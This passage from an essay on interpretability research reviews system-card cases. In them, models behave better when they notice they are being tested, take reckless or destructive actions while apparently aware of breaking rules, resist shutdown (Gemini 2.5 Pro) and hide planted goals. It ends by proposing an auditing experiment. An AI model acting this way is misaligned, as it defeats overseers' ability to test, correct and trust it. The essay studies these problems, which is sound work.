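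One experiment repeated the approach used with Sonnet 4.5. According to the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the card, suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The suppression had a limited effect on other tests and little effect on awareness that the model did not put into words. Anthropic suggests that Opus may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it may recognise a harmful request partly by noticing that the request looks like a test. In the second case, suppressing that recognition removes a safeguard the model would also have in real use. Mowshowitz thinks finding out which explanation is true should not be very difficult.

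Anthropic built directions for emotions in Claude Mythos Preview by comparing its activations on stories about characters who felt them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the system card, reports that steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them. The labels could mislead a developer into assuming that a happier model would be safer. Researchers had to run the experiment to learn the actual effect, and they still can't explain the mechanism.

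In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules while it did so. This affects how to fix the problem, because a model that doesn't know a rule needs different training from one that ignores it. But "aware" may overstate what could be just a set of active features, and the evidence would be stronger if suppressing those features changed the behaviour. Anthropic also says that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, which anyone can measure from its outputs.

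The cases needed different amounts of understanding:

| Case | What the researchers used | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 behaves well in tests | A direction | The direction may itself affect misbehaviour |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro resists shutdown | Only its outputs and written reasoning | Some other models resisted even with the clearer instruction |
| Opus 4.6 ignores a tool's result | Descriptions of its activations and part of a mechanism | Researchers examined only a few examples |
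| Mythos Preview takes destructive actions | Directions for emotions | Nobody has explained why they have this effect |
| A model hides a goal | Various methods, including sparse autoencoders and data searches | Suspicious documents may have given it away |

None of these cases needed a complete mechanism, which supports Google DeepMind's position. Gao could fairly answer that the list contains only problems somebody noticed. A hidden goal that no direction or written reasoning revealed would not appear in any system card. The list can therefore show that partial methods are useful without showing how much they miss.

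These cards also come from a single developer assessing its own products. Outsiders generally can't repeat the experiments because they don't have the model weights, so they have to trust that the developer reported the experiments that found nothing as well as the ones that worked.

### Evidence that would settle parts of the dispute

Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complicated method, including full reverse engineering, if it verifiably worked on an important task. The most persuasive case would be one where prompting, probes and steering all failed and a circuit revealed the cause. Gao's position depends on his claim that researchers can measure steady progress. It would be much weaker if stricter tests kept giving scores of zero for years, or if circuits became unmanageable again as soon as sparse models grew. It would also be weaker if simple steering vectors kept working through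 several generations of very different models, since he expects such methods to break.

For Biderman and colleagues, the important result would be using an explanation to correctly predict, before training, something other than the loss. Repeated failure would suggest that only the loss follows useful regularities. Their criticism of later fixes would be less convincing if developers produced safety training that kept working with unusual wording, in less common languages and after further fine-tuning. Hendrycks and Hiscott ask people to judge the field by its record, so their own view should change if researchers used an explanation of a circuit in a large model to correctly predict rare failures that studying directions or outputs had not revealed.

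A better version of the auditing exercise could test several of these claims at once. Researchers could train 20 models, give ten of them hidden goals, and remove any documents that would reveal those goals. They could then randomly assign teams to work with outputs alone, with probes and steering, or with circuits, and give each team equal time. The ten normal models are essential for measuring false accusations, since a team could catch every model with a hidden goal by accusing all 20. Another team, given only the training data and early checkpoints, could try to predict which models would end up with a hidden goal.

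Even this would test only goals that researchers had planted. Planted goals are probably easier to find than goals that develop by accident, because researchers train them in deliberately and consistently. Researchers can't include an accidental goal in such a test until they find a model that has one.
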